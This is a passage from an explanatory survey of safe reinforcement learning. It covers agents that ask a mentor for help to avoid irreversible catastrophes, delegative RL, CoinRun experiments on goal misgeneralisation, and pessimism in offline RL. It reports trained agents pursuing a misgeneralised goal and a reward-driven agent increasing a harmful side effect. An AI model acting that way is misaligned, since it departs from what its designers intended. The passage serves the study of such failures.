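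Some assumption like this is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it could not do so even in settings where ordinary learning is easy.

The agent doesn't need to know L. It also doesn't need the whole description of its situation, as long as it can measure how far the present input is from the nearest relevant one on record. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues use spots on an X-ray to illustrate how the choice of description matters. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, a description that treats size as a plain number violates the assumption, and a better one would put the two spots far apart.

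However, the description also has to include whatever matters. If it leaves out flowers, a bare stretch of ground and a planted one have the same description, so the distance between them is zero. If the mentor drives over one and avoids the other, no value of L can satisfy the inequality. A designer who never thought of flowers can therefore still cause trouble, through the description instead of the reward function.

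### Too many separate lessons

Local generalisation is not enough by itself to prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than the number of steps it takes, then in some settings it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor never would.

In their construction, the input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. They divide the range into equal sections and pick the right action for each by a separate coin toss. The right action carries no risk, while the wrong one carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at both edges. Local generalisation holds because the risk changes gradually, but the agent can't learn anything about one section from the mentor's choice in another.

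With a million steps, ten thousand sections and L = 1, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. An agent that asks a thousand questions leaves at least nine thousand sections unexplored, where it can only guess. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The proof uses more sections than there are questions but fewer than there are steps, which is always possible if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. With a thousand sections, the agent could have asked about each one, and with a million, the wrong actions would be so close to safe that an agent that always chose them would still survive with a probability of about 78%. The proof works even if the agent knows L and sees the whole list of inputs in advance.

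Real mentors' choices follow more of a pattern than coin tosses do. For example, a mentor might cross the pond whenever the ice is thicker than some limit, so the agent only has to learn that limit. Learning theorists measure the complexity of a class of policies by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies can produce every possible combination of answers. Policies with a single limit have a VC dimension of 1, because no such policy crosses on the thinner of two sheets of ice and refuses the thicker. The coin-toss mentors have a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without bound as T does.

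Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's policy and has a finite VC dimension. They also assume that the inputs are somewhat random, so that no adversary can choose each one exactly. If an adversary can, they require the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension instead. This is a stricter condition, which fails even for the class of policies that each apply a single threshold. These are the standard conditions for learning when no mistake is fatal. Their main result is that the same conditions are enough when mistakes can be fatal, given a mentor and local generalisation.

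### Two reasons to ask

The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar inputs.

The agent learns with Hedge, which starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each policy the same weight. At each step, the agent picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight. On a random fraction of steps, it also asks the mentor what he would do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. Policies that often differ from the mentor soon have almost no weight, so the agent rarely picks one that would act differently from him.

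The familiarity check applies to whatever action Hedge proposes. The agent keeps a record of the unfamiliar inputs it has asked about and what the mentor did each time. It finds the nearest recorded input where the mentor took the proposed action, and asks for help if that input is too far from the current one. Suppose Hedge proposes crossing the pond on 8 centimetres of ice. The agent needs a record of the mentor crossing on ice of about that thickness. A record of the mentor walking round the pond when the ice was 8 centimetres thick doesn't count, because the mentor took a different action.

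Designers set both parts with a single number ε. The agent asks at random with probability 1/√(εT), and it treats an input as unfamiliar if the distance is greater than ε^(1/n). With this rate of random questions, Hedge departs from the mentor about εT times, if we ignore constants and logarithms. By local generalisation, each departure on a familiar input adds at most L times the permitted distance to the risk. The regret is therefore at most about

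$$\varepsilon T \times L\,\varepsilon^{1/n} = L\,T\,\varepsilon^{1+1/n}$$

The recommended ε is 0.0001 for a million steps, one dimension and L = 1. The agent asks for help at random on one step in ten, and Hedge makes about a hundred mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.01.

The agent needs both Hedge and the familiarity check to stay safe. With Hedge alone, any of its hundred mistakes could be fatal. The familiarity check makes each mistake nearly harmless, but without Hedge the agent might make one at every step. Over a million steps, each with a 0.0001 risk of a fatal mistake, its chance of survival would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

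The familiarity check also leads the agent to ask questions. About ten thousand intervals of length 0.0001 fit between 0 and 1, so the agent needs roughly that many questions to cover the range. It may also ask about an input very close to a recorded one if Hedge picks an action that the mentor didn't take there, but this happens mostly when Hedge is wrong, which is rare. In this example, the hundred thousand random questions far outnumber the rest.

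### How often the agent has to ask

With the recommended ε, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of questions and the regret are at most about

$$T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}$$

The table gives some values calculated from these formulas.

| Steps | Input dimensions | Share of steps with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
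| 1 million | 3 | 37% | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 3% | 0.001 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 23% | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 61% | 0.37 |

With ten dimensions and a million steps, the mentor might have to answer a question on 72% of the steps, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe could still be about 52 percentage points below the mentor's. The job would have to last 10⁴² steps to bring questions down to 10% of steps and regret down to 0.01. Ten numbers is also a very short description of a situation. If each situation were described by a thousand numbers, the agent could ask on 99.7% of a million steps.

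The neglected terms make the bounds larger. The regret bound contains a factor of log T, which is about 14 for a million steps, as well as L and the VC dimension. But these are worst-case upper bounds, so a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions, especially if its inputs stay within a small part of the space. The theorem establishes that such an agent is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that a mentor could practically answer all its questions.

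### When actions change the future

So far the agent has only had to survive, and its regret compares it with the mentor on the inputs the agent receives. By this measure, a robot that has fallen into the pond would again score well from then on. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study environments where actions affect which states come next, possibly permanently, and where the agent also has to collect reward. They compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. An agent that enters Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven now has a regret of T − 1.

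Their proof turns an ordinary learner into a safe and useful one in three steps, which they call reductions.

They begin with any learner that does well when it sees the mentor's action at every step, and show it only a random sample of his actions. If it sees one action in a hundred, it makes at most about a hundred times as many mistakes in total as it makes on the sampled steps. For example, a learner that would make at most five mistakes before finding the mentor's policy if it saw every action would now make at most about five hundred.

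The next reduction adds the same familiarity check, which turns a limit on the number of mistakes into a limit on the total risk of catastrophe. Any suitable learner can now replace Hedge.

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It proves that an agent with a general guarantee against catastrophe must also earn nearly as much reward as its mentor. The guarantee has to hold in every environment, and staying put is safe only in some. A robot that never leaves its shed earns nothing, and it isn't safe if the shed is about to flood and the mentor would have driven out.

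The proof relies on the agent never seeing its payoffs, so the guarantee against catastrophe covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into particular states, such as those where the robot has finished its errand. If the agent were much less likely than the mentor to reach those states, it would violate the guarantee for that payoff function.

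Suppose the guarantee limits the total shortfall in payoffs to 0.03. At any step, the agent is then at most about three percentage points less likely than the mentor to be in any given set of states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so being in worse states costs it at most about 0.03 per step. Choosing different actions in those states costs at most 0.03 more over the whole run. In general, if R is the limit on the shortfall in payoffs, the loss of reward is at most

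$$(T+1)\,R$$

This works only because R shrinks as T grows. If R stayed constant, the bound would allow the agent to lose the same share of reward no matter how long it ran.

The number of questions and the loss of reward both grow as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. With one dimension and a million steps, the agent asks on about 3% of steps and loses at most about 3% of the possible reward. With ten dimensions, both figures are about 53%. (The 2024 version asks more often but has a tighter limit on catastrophe, which is 0.01 with one dimension, compared with about 0.03 here.) Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for agents that can recover from any error. The danger of permanent errors therefore doesn't worsen the rate of learning when the agent has a mentor to ask.

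The agent doesn't observe its rewards either, so it will do nearly as well as the mentor on any reward function, including one that gives proper weight to the flowers. This protects against side effects more strongly than the precedent theorems do, since it also covers small harms that the mentor does occasionally. If the mentor crosses the flower bed only when he is late, an agent whose input includes the time will learn to do the same rather than start crossing every day.

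Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Making the finite list of policies takes a lot of computation, the agent has to know the mentor's class of policies and observe everything relevant, and the number of questions grows at a barely sublinear rate when n is large. The check also requires perfect distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. They suggest that a record of earlier behaviour could remove the need to cover the whole space with questions. They also want agents that can be cautious without a mentor, for instance by learning from bad but survivable experiences, as people do from food poisoning.

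### Doing better than a mediocre mentor

An agent that only imitates its mentor cannot improve on the mentor. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) had already described an agent that can do better. It may hand over any single decision to an advisor, who plays the part of the mentor. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the reward still achievable in the long run, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action in every state.

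Such an advisor can perform poorly. If every action is safe, even an advisor who acts entirely at random qualifies. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would be safe, but it would earn only an average reward, and the share of reward it loses would never shrink.

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. This check resembles the worst-case rule, but the agent uses it only to decide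 which actions it may take by itself. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability becomes too small, which leaves a small chance of dropping the true one.

The agent can surpass the advisor by doing consistently what he does only sometimes. With the coin-flipping advisor in Cohen and Hutter's example, it would learn to choose heads almost every time. It still can't invent an action that the advisor would never take, so it won't pick up the pot of gold unless he occasionally does.

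Kosoy proves limits on both the lost reward and the number of delegations. If γ is the discount factor, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. The lost reward is at most about this number raised to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations is at most about its fourth root. For a million steps, this gives a loss of about 3% and 32 delegations, ignoring all other factors in the limits. No agent in this report comes close to asking so few questions.

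But with ten hypotheses, four actions and an advisor who takes the best action one time in ten, those other factors make the bound on lost reward at least 75 times larger, and the bound guarantees nothing unless about 32 million steps matter. This multiplier also grows faster than the number of hypotheses. The analysis assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. Plaut and colleagues object that with a finite number of states, an agent can eventually ask about every one of them, which is impossible when no situation repeats exactly.

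Improving on the advisor also means relying on the reward function again. Suppose the advisor crosses the flower bed one day in ten, and the reward function counts only how quickly the errand is done. Crossing is safe by Kosoy's definition, since it doesn't reduce later reward, and it also earns the most reward. Kosoy's agent will therefore cross every day, so in this example the pursuit of reward that lets it outperform the advisor also makes the side effect worse. The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe has no reason to cross more often than its mentor, because it gains nothing from the extra reward.

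### The coin that moved

Both guarantees that use familiarity assume that the agent can recognise an unfamiliar situation. Plaut also took part in experiments that tested whether trained agents can do this.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over ledges and avoids monsters to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for the coin and nothing otherwise. The coin was always at the far right during training, but it could be anywhere in the test levels. Agents trained this way are known to run to the right-hand wall and ignore the coin on the way. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the real one only during training.

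The researchers let the agent ask for help at any step. When it asked, a second agent, trained on the test levels, chose the action. The first agent did not learn from this help. The researchers tried many thresholds for asking, to compare methods that asked equally often, and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

The first signals for asking for help were based on the agent's own uncertainty about what to do. A trained agent gives each possible action a score, which it converts into a probability. If the agent is confident, one action has most of the probability. Depending on the version, the agent asked for help when the highest probability or score was low, when the chosen action had a low probability or score, or when the probabilities were widely spread. All five versions collected the coin more often than an agent without help, even when they rarely asked, and they did not differ significantly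 from one another.

But they hardly ever asked for help when they met the coin in its new place. Most of their requests came at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. In a game this mistake loses ten points, but a driving agent that asked for help only once it was on the ice would be no safer than one that never asked.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detection method. It trains a neural network to map familiar observations close to a central point, and treats any observation that lands far from it as unusual. This is fairly close to the familiarity check in the theory. Applied to the raw images, it was barely better than the signals of doubt, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the image, but the resulting requests for help still had no apparent connection with the coin.

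An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat every agent that relied on a signal of doubt and did about as well as the one that used the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it gained from asking early in the level, while the coin was still ahead.

To find out whether better timing was possible, they trained two further programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. Designers could rarely do this in practice, because they rarely have the situations that will surprise their agent. Both programs did far better than every other method, and they also outperformed the agent that gave the help. The one that received the screen image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4%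 without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was and where the agent tended to jump over it.

This suggests that the agent's internal representation did not contain the coin at all. During training, running right had always been enough, so the agent had no need to detect the coin. The same problem could lead to side effects. A robot that learned to run errands in gardens where flowers made no difference to its reward may not represent flowers internally. It could then represent a planted bed and a bare one identically, and a familiarity check based on that representation would not prompt it to ask for help.

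### Nineteen environments

One game with one odd coin is limited evidence, so the same group built a larger test. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of grid puzzles, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, an agent trained on one version of the task and was tested on another, such as a larger maze, a harder level or objects of a new shape and colour. An expert was available only during the test. Each step under the expert's control reduced the agent's reward by some fraction of the average reward per step, and the researchers combined the results for several penalty sizes.

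The agent could not practise with the expert, so the researchers simulated that interaction to choose how readily it should ask for help. They trained a deliberately weaker version of the agent, let it work on the training tasks, and had the original agent play the expert. In 14 of the 19 environments, the best-performing method was one that used this simulation. However, the researchers had to leave out environments where they couldn't make the weaker agent fail to about the right degree, so the approach may work less well in general.

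Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 resulting policies. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. The signals of doubt did significantly better than Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, in 10 of the 19 environments. But Deep SVDD was run with its default settings, which makes this result weaker evidence against anomaly detection.

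These results also don't show that random questions are enough for safety, because the experiments measured average reward. On that measure, help on half of the difficult steps is worth about half as much as help on all of them. When payoffs are multiplied together, it may be worth almost nothing. An agent that asks at random on nine steps out of ten, and meets twenty steps on which it would be ruined without help, gets through all twenty only about 12% of the time. In the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, random questions teach the agent its mentor's policy, and the familiarity check handles the dangerous steps.

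In three environments, some methods came close to the best performance achievable by training on the test version. One of these environments was a grid puzzle in which the agent has to get past a strip of lava. The anomaly detector worked well there when applied to the agent's internal features and action probabilities, as did the gap between the agent's two most probable actions. Training gave the agent a reason to represent the lava, which was deadly in that version too, but no such reason to represent the coin in CoinRun.

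The robot arm tasks were much harder. In box packing, the best practical method scored 0.73, while even the weakest program trained on the test version scored 0.83. The gaps were larger in the other four tasks. Danesh and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the methods being simple, since they only compare a single score with a fixed threshold. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test helped little in most environments, but replacing the threshold with a trained network greatly improved results in 10 of the 19.

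These trained networks did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they were given the raw observations alongside or instead of the agent's internal features and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this to mean that an agent trained only to work alone learns little usable information about its own uncertainty.

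## Learning from a fixed record: pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Few people have time to answer hundreds of thousands of questions from a robot, but many organisations keep records of what people and machines have done, such as patient files and driving logs. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed record of this kind, with no new trials. Because the learner doesn't act during training, it can't do anything dangerous, but it also can't test its guesses. Researchers in this field turned to pessimism mainly because agents without it performed badly.

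### Overrated by accident

Suppose a record covers two actions, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The record contains 1,000 trials of action A, with an average reward of 0.60, and four trials of action B, with an average of 0.75. A learner that goes by the averages picks B. But an action that succeeds only half the time still has a 5 in 16 chance of succeeding at least three times out of four, so B's average is weak evidence that B is better.

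The problem grows with the number of actions. Suppose the record contains twenty actions like B, each with four trials and a true success rate of one half. The chance that at least one of them has an average of 0.75 or more is about 99.9%, so the learner will almost certainly choose a worse action than A. Each average is unbiased on its own, but choosing the highest one introduces bias because it often belongs to an action that got lucky. Actions with few trials are the most likely to have misleadingly high averages, since their averages vary the most. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, because the learner's choice and its errors depend on the same data.

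An agent that can still act will correct this mistake, because it tries B a few more times and the average falls. An offline learner keeps the mistake until deployment. Mistakes also spread in tasks with several steps, because the learner estimates an action's value partly from its own estimate of the best action in the next state. If that estimate is too high, every action that leads to that state looks better than it is.

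The usual remedy is a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a margin that grows as the data behind it shrink. Hoeffding's inequality provides a suitable margin for rewards between 0 and 1. With n independent trials, the true mean is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the average with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The table uses δ = 0.05, which gives 95% confidence for each action.

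| | Trials | Average | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Action B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 1 |

(The formula puts B's upper bound at 1.43, but the reward can't exceed 1.)

A pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds and picks A, while an optimistic explorer compares the upper bounds and picks B. Picking B is sensible if the explorer can learn from the result. Many exploring agents do this by adding a bonus to the value of actions they know little about. The algorithm that Jin and colleagues analyse subtracts the bonus instead.

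### Which actions the record has to cover

The main guarantee for this rule takes only a few lines to prove. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy and V̲(π) for its lower bound. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one with the highest lower bound, which the learner chooses. Its loss splits into three terms:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\underline{V}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\underline{V}(\pi^*)-\underline{V}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\underline{V}(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

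The middle term can't be positive, because no policy has a higher lower bound than π̂. The last term can't be positive either, because a lower bound is never above the true value. The loss is therefore at most the first term, which is how far the learner underestimates the best policy's value.

If A is the better action, its true mean is at most one margin above its average, and the learner subtracts another margin, so the loss is at most two margins, or about 0.09. That limit would stay the same even if the record contained a hundred more actions like B, as long as all the bounds held. If B is the better action, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.36, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

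A learner that goes by the averages lacks this protection. Its last term is how much it overrates the policy it chose, which can be large. It needs good data on every policy that might look attractive by accident, whereas the pessimistic learner needs good data only on the best one. Researchers use the term coverage for how well the record includes the situations and actions that would arise under a policy.

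Jin and colleagues extended the argument to tasks with H steps, where the loss is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

Γ is the margin for a state and action, and the average is over the situations the best policy would lead to. If an errand takes ten steps and the margin is 0.02 at each step of the best route, the loss is at most 0.4, however little the record contains about other routes. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case for a class of problems with a simple linear structure.

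This argument doesn't require π* to be the best policy. The learner does nearly as well as any policy that the record covers well, including the policy of whoever made the record, so it can nearly match a competent mentor without asking him anything. However, the record has to come from the same environment the agent will act in. If a robot has records of a thousand safe summer trips through the garden, its margins for that route will be narrow, and they will be too narrow once the route is icy.

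Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure coverage with a number they call C*. It compares how often the best policy would take an action in a given state with how often that state and action occur in the record. If there is only one state and the best action makes up a tenth of the record, C* is 10. If the record never contains the best action, C* is infinite. With N recorded trials, the pessimistic learner's loss is at most about

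$$\sqrt{C^*/N}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For C* = 10 and N = 1,000, this is 0.1.

Pessimism isn't always the best choice, even for a good record. Suppose the best action makes up 60% of 1,000 trials. A learner could ignore the rewards and copy the most common action, with less than a one in 700 million chance of picking the wrong one, but it would have to know that whoever made the record usually chose well. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in problems with a single state, lower confidence bounds can't match the best method for both good and bad records. When there are several kinds of situation and each calls for one decision, the pessimistic rule achieves the best possible rate for records of any quality, and using it doesn't require knowing how good the record is.

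### Conservative Q-learning and MOReL

Counting trials works when there are two actions, but not when the input is a robot's camera, which never records exactly the same image twice. In 2020, researchers proposed several ways to make neural networks pessimistic without counting. Two of the best known are Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and MOReL.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues presented the first in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A Q-value is the total reward that an agent expects if it takes a certain action now and follows its policy afterwards. Ordinary methods train a network to predict Q-values by reducing its prediction errors on the record. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the quantity that the network minimises:

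$$k\,\Big(E_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-E_{a\sim\text{record}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The first average is over actions that the current policy would choose, and the second is over actions in the record. Minimising the difference lowers the values of actions that the policy is likely to choose but the record rarely contains, and raises the values of recorded actions. If the policy chooses actions with the same frequencies as the record, the two averages cancel. The number k sets the strength of this effect.

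*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) contrasts conservative Q-learning with other offline methods, which force the policy to stay close to the data. Conservative Q-learning instead removes the inflated values that would lead the policy away from the data, without constraining the policy directly. Kumar and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of the policy's value is a lower bound on the true value under mild conditions, including that the policy changes slowly during training.

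The size of the underestimate depends on how far the policy departs from the record. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), if the network makes no approximation errors, the underestimate is governed by

$$\sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{rec}}(a)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{rec}}(a)}$$

where π_rec(a) is how often the record contains action a in that state. Suppose a gardener's robot took the familiar path on 90% of recorded trips and a short cut on 10%. The sum is 9 for a policy that always takes the short cut, and about 0.11 for one that always takes the familiar path. For an action that the record never contains, it is infinite.

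This is a rather crude measure of ignorance. If the record covers a million trips, the learner has 100,000 examples of the short cut and should know its value well, but the sum is still 9. Unless somebody reduces k as the data grow, the short cut will look worse than it is. This may explain a result in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which trained conservative Q-learning agents on mixtures of expert and random behaviour and found that they did worse as the random share rose.

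The method did well on many standard tests. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports results on fifteen datasets from D4RL, a widely used benchmark. The datasets record three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running half-cheetah. A score of 0 roughly matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an expert. The table compares conservative Q-learning with behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions.

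| Robot and type of record | Average score in the record | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 85.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 79.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 74.1 |
| Half-cheetah, random | −0.1 | 1.9 | 30.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 57.2 |

"Medium" records come from a half-trained agent, and "medium-replay" records come from the many policies such an agent passed through during training. Conservative Q-learning beat behaviour cloning on 11 of the 15 datasets. The other four were the three expert records, where a learner has little to gain by departing from the recorded behaviour, and the random record for the hopper, where both methods scored below 4.

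MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues proposed in 2020, puts pessimism into a learned model of the environment. The learner trains several dynamics models on the record and treats a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions for it differ widely. It then builds an altered model in which every unknown pair leads to a halt state, which gives a low reward and which the agent can never leave. It can use any ordinary planning method to search for the best policy in the altered model.

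This altered model closely resembles μ_E, the copy of the true world in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof where reward stops once event E happens. MOReL builds such a model directly, with unfamiliar actions in place of E. The models' predictions may agree and all be wrong, in which case the learner doesn't detect that an action is unfamiliar.

Rashidinejad and colleagues note that methods that keep the policy close to the record had done better on near-expert data, while methods that learn a model had done better on random data. This makes sense, since copying the record works well only when the recorded behaviour is good.

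Both methods are now several years old. ATAC, a method from 2022, scored higher than conservative Q-learning on 10 of the 15 datasets in the runs by Li and colleagues. It trains the policy against an adversary that searches for low estimates of the policy's value that still fit the record. The adversary that michaelcohen suggested for the pessimistic agent would work in much the same way.

By 2026, researchers were applying the same ideas outside the robot benchmarks. Liu, Sun and Zheng derived a bound for proxy rewards that correlate with the true reward. The bound contains the same kind of squared distance as conservative Q-learning, but measured from a reference policy instead of a record. Other researchers use pessimism when they train language models on human preferences, where the fixed record is a set of comparisons between answers.

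### The case against pessimism

The guarantee shows that pessimism works when the record covers a good policy, but it doesn't show that other rules would do worse. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, examined this for problems with a single state. They considered rules that score each action by its average plus

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of trials. A negative a makes the rule pessimistic, a positive a makes it optimistic, and a = 0 means that the learner goes by the averages.

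They first compared these rules by their minimax regret, meaning the expected loss in the worst possible problem with the same number of trials for each action. As long as a is not too large in either direction, all of these rules come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result, so pessimism has no advantage by this standard.

This happens because the worst problem always involves the action with the fewest trials. In the example, the pessimistic learner does worst if B is excellent, the optimistic learner does worst if B is terrible, and four trials can't rule out either. The 1,000 trials of A don't help with the worst case, so the criterion can't distinguish a learner that uses them well from one that ignores them.

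Xiao and colleagues then looked at individual problems, where the rules perform very differently. The pessimistic rule does well if the record has many trials of at least one good action. The optimistic rule does well if the record has many trials of every action worse than some good action, because it can then rule out the worse actions and choose from the rest. The second condition is usually harder to meet.

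To make this precise, suppose the record has many trials of m actions out of k, chosen at random, and one trial of each of the others. The probability that pessimism has a better bound than optimism is at least

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

This is 1/2 with two actions, one of them well tested, and 251/252 with ten actions, five of them well tested. Simulations were consistent with this. Each rule did best on half of the two-action problems, and pessimism soon did best on nearly all problems as the number of actions grew.

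But no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, Xiao and colleagues can construct a problem where that rule's loss is arbitrarily many times the loss of another reasonable rule that happens to suit the problem. They conclude that the usual criteria aren't enough to choose a rule.

They defend pessimism with a different criterion, which measures the loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action. A large loss is therefore excusable only if the record contains little about that action. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the optimistic rule and the averages can do arbitrarily worse.

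This is a fair description of when pessimism works, but a weaker argument for using pessimism. Someone who suspects that the record contains only bad behaviour has no reason to adopt a criterion that allows large losses in that case. The criterion is much more natural when the record shows competent people at work.

The tie under the minimax criterion also depends on the possible losses being about equal in both directions. Suppose the robot knows that the familiar path is worth 5, while an untested short cut could be worth anything from −20 to 8. Keeping to the path loses at most 3 compared with the better choice, while taking the short cut could lose 25, so the minimax criterion favours caution too. The objection is therefore much weaker where a catastrophe is possible and a tolerable option is known.

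### Training on the wrong reward

The guarantees so far assume that the rewards in the record are correct, so they don't cover side effects. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the rewards are wrong, and their experiments come closest to testing the joint claim.

They made three altered versions of existing records. One set every reward to zero, one replaced each reward with a random number between 0 and 1, and one reversed the sign of the true reward, so that the learner was rewarded for the opposite of what the designers wanted. They then trained ordinary offline methods on the altered records and scored the resulting policies by the true reward.

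Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents in all, using ATAC, conservative Q-learning, PSPI, IQL and the decision transformer, on the D4RL data, robot-arm tasks and a set of safety tasks. ATAC and PSPI are pessimistic by design and come with proofs. IQL has no explicit pessimism but stays fairly close to the data. The decision transformer learns to predict actions from past behaviour and a desired total reward.

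The table shows ATAC's average scores over ten training runs. In the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the moments when the hopper or walker fell over, so the table includes runs with the true reward and the same deletions. The half-cheetah's episodes never end early.

| Robot and record | Behaviour cloning | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
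|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
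| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | – | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The most striking result comes from the hopper's medium record, where agents trained with no useful reward beat both the behaviour in the record and the agents trained with the true reward. Nothing in the altered rewards encouraged staying upright, but the agents trained on them did so for nearly all of the 1,000 steps in an episode, while the hoppers in the record lasted 457 steps on average.

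Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with a bias in what gets recorded. When a hopper falls, its episode ends, and so does the record. The learner has no data on what comes next, so a pessimistic method assumes the worst. The learner can avoid this assumed outcome only by behaving in a way that the record covers indefinitely, which for a hopper means staying upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

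In their theory, a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves almost as if it were maximising the reward it was given under a hidden constraint never to leave the situations and actions in the record. The proof uses all the reward functions that agree with the recorded rewards but may be much lower elsewhere. A pessimistic method has to do well under all of them, including one with a heavy penalty for leaving the record. This is much the same device as Cohen and Hutter's μ_E.

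The constraint can outweigh even a reversed reward. If the reversed reward is −1 for every step and γ is 0.99, staying upright forever is worth −100. An agent that learns by acting, as in ordinary (online) reinforcement learning, would learn to fall as soon as possible, because that ends the episode and stops the losses. In Li and colleagues' settings, ATAC and PSPI can lower their estimate for unrecorded behaviour to −200, so staying upright looks better at −100.

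Li and colleagues say that online learning lacks this robustness. An online agent explores, so a wrong reward is harmless only if it correctly ranks all the policies the agent might try. For a pessimistic offline learner, the reward has to correctly rank only the policies that stay within the record, and if all of those are good, the reward hardly matters.

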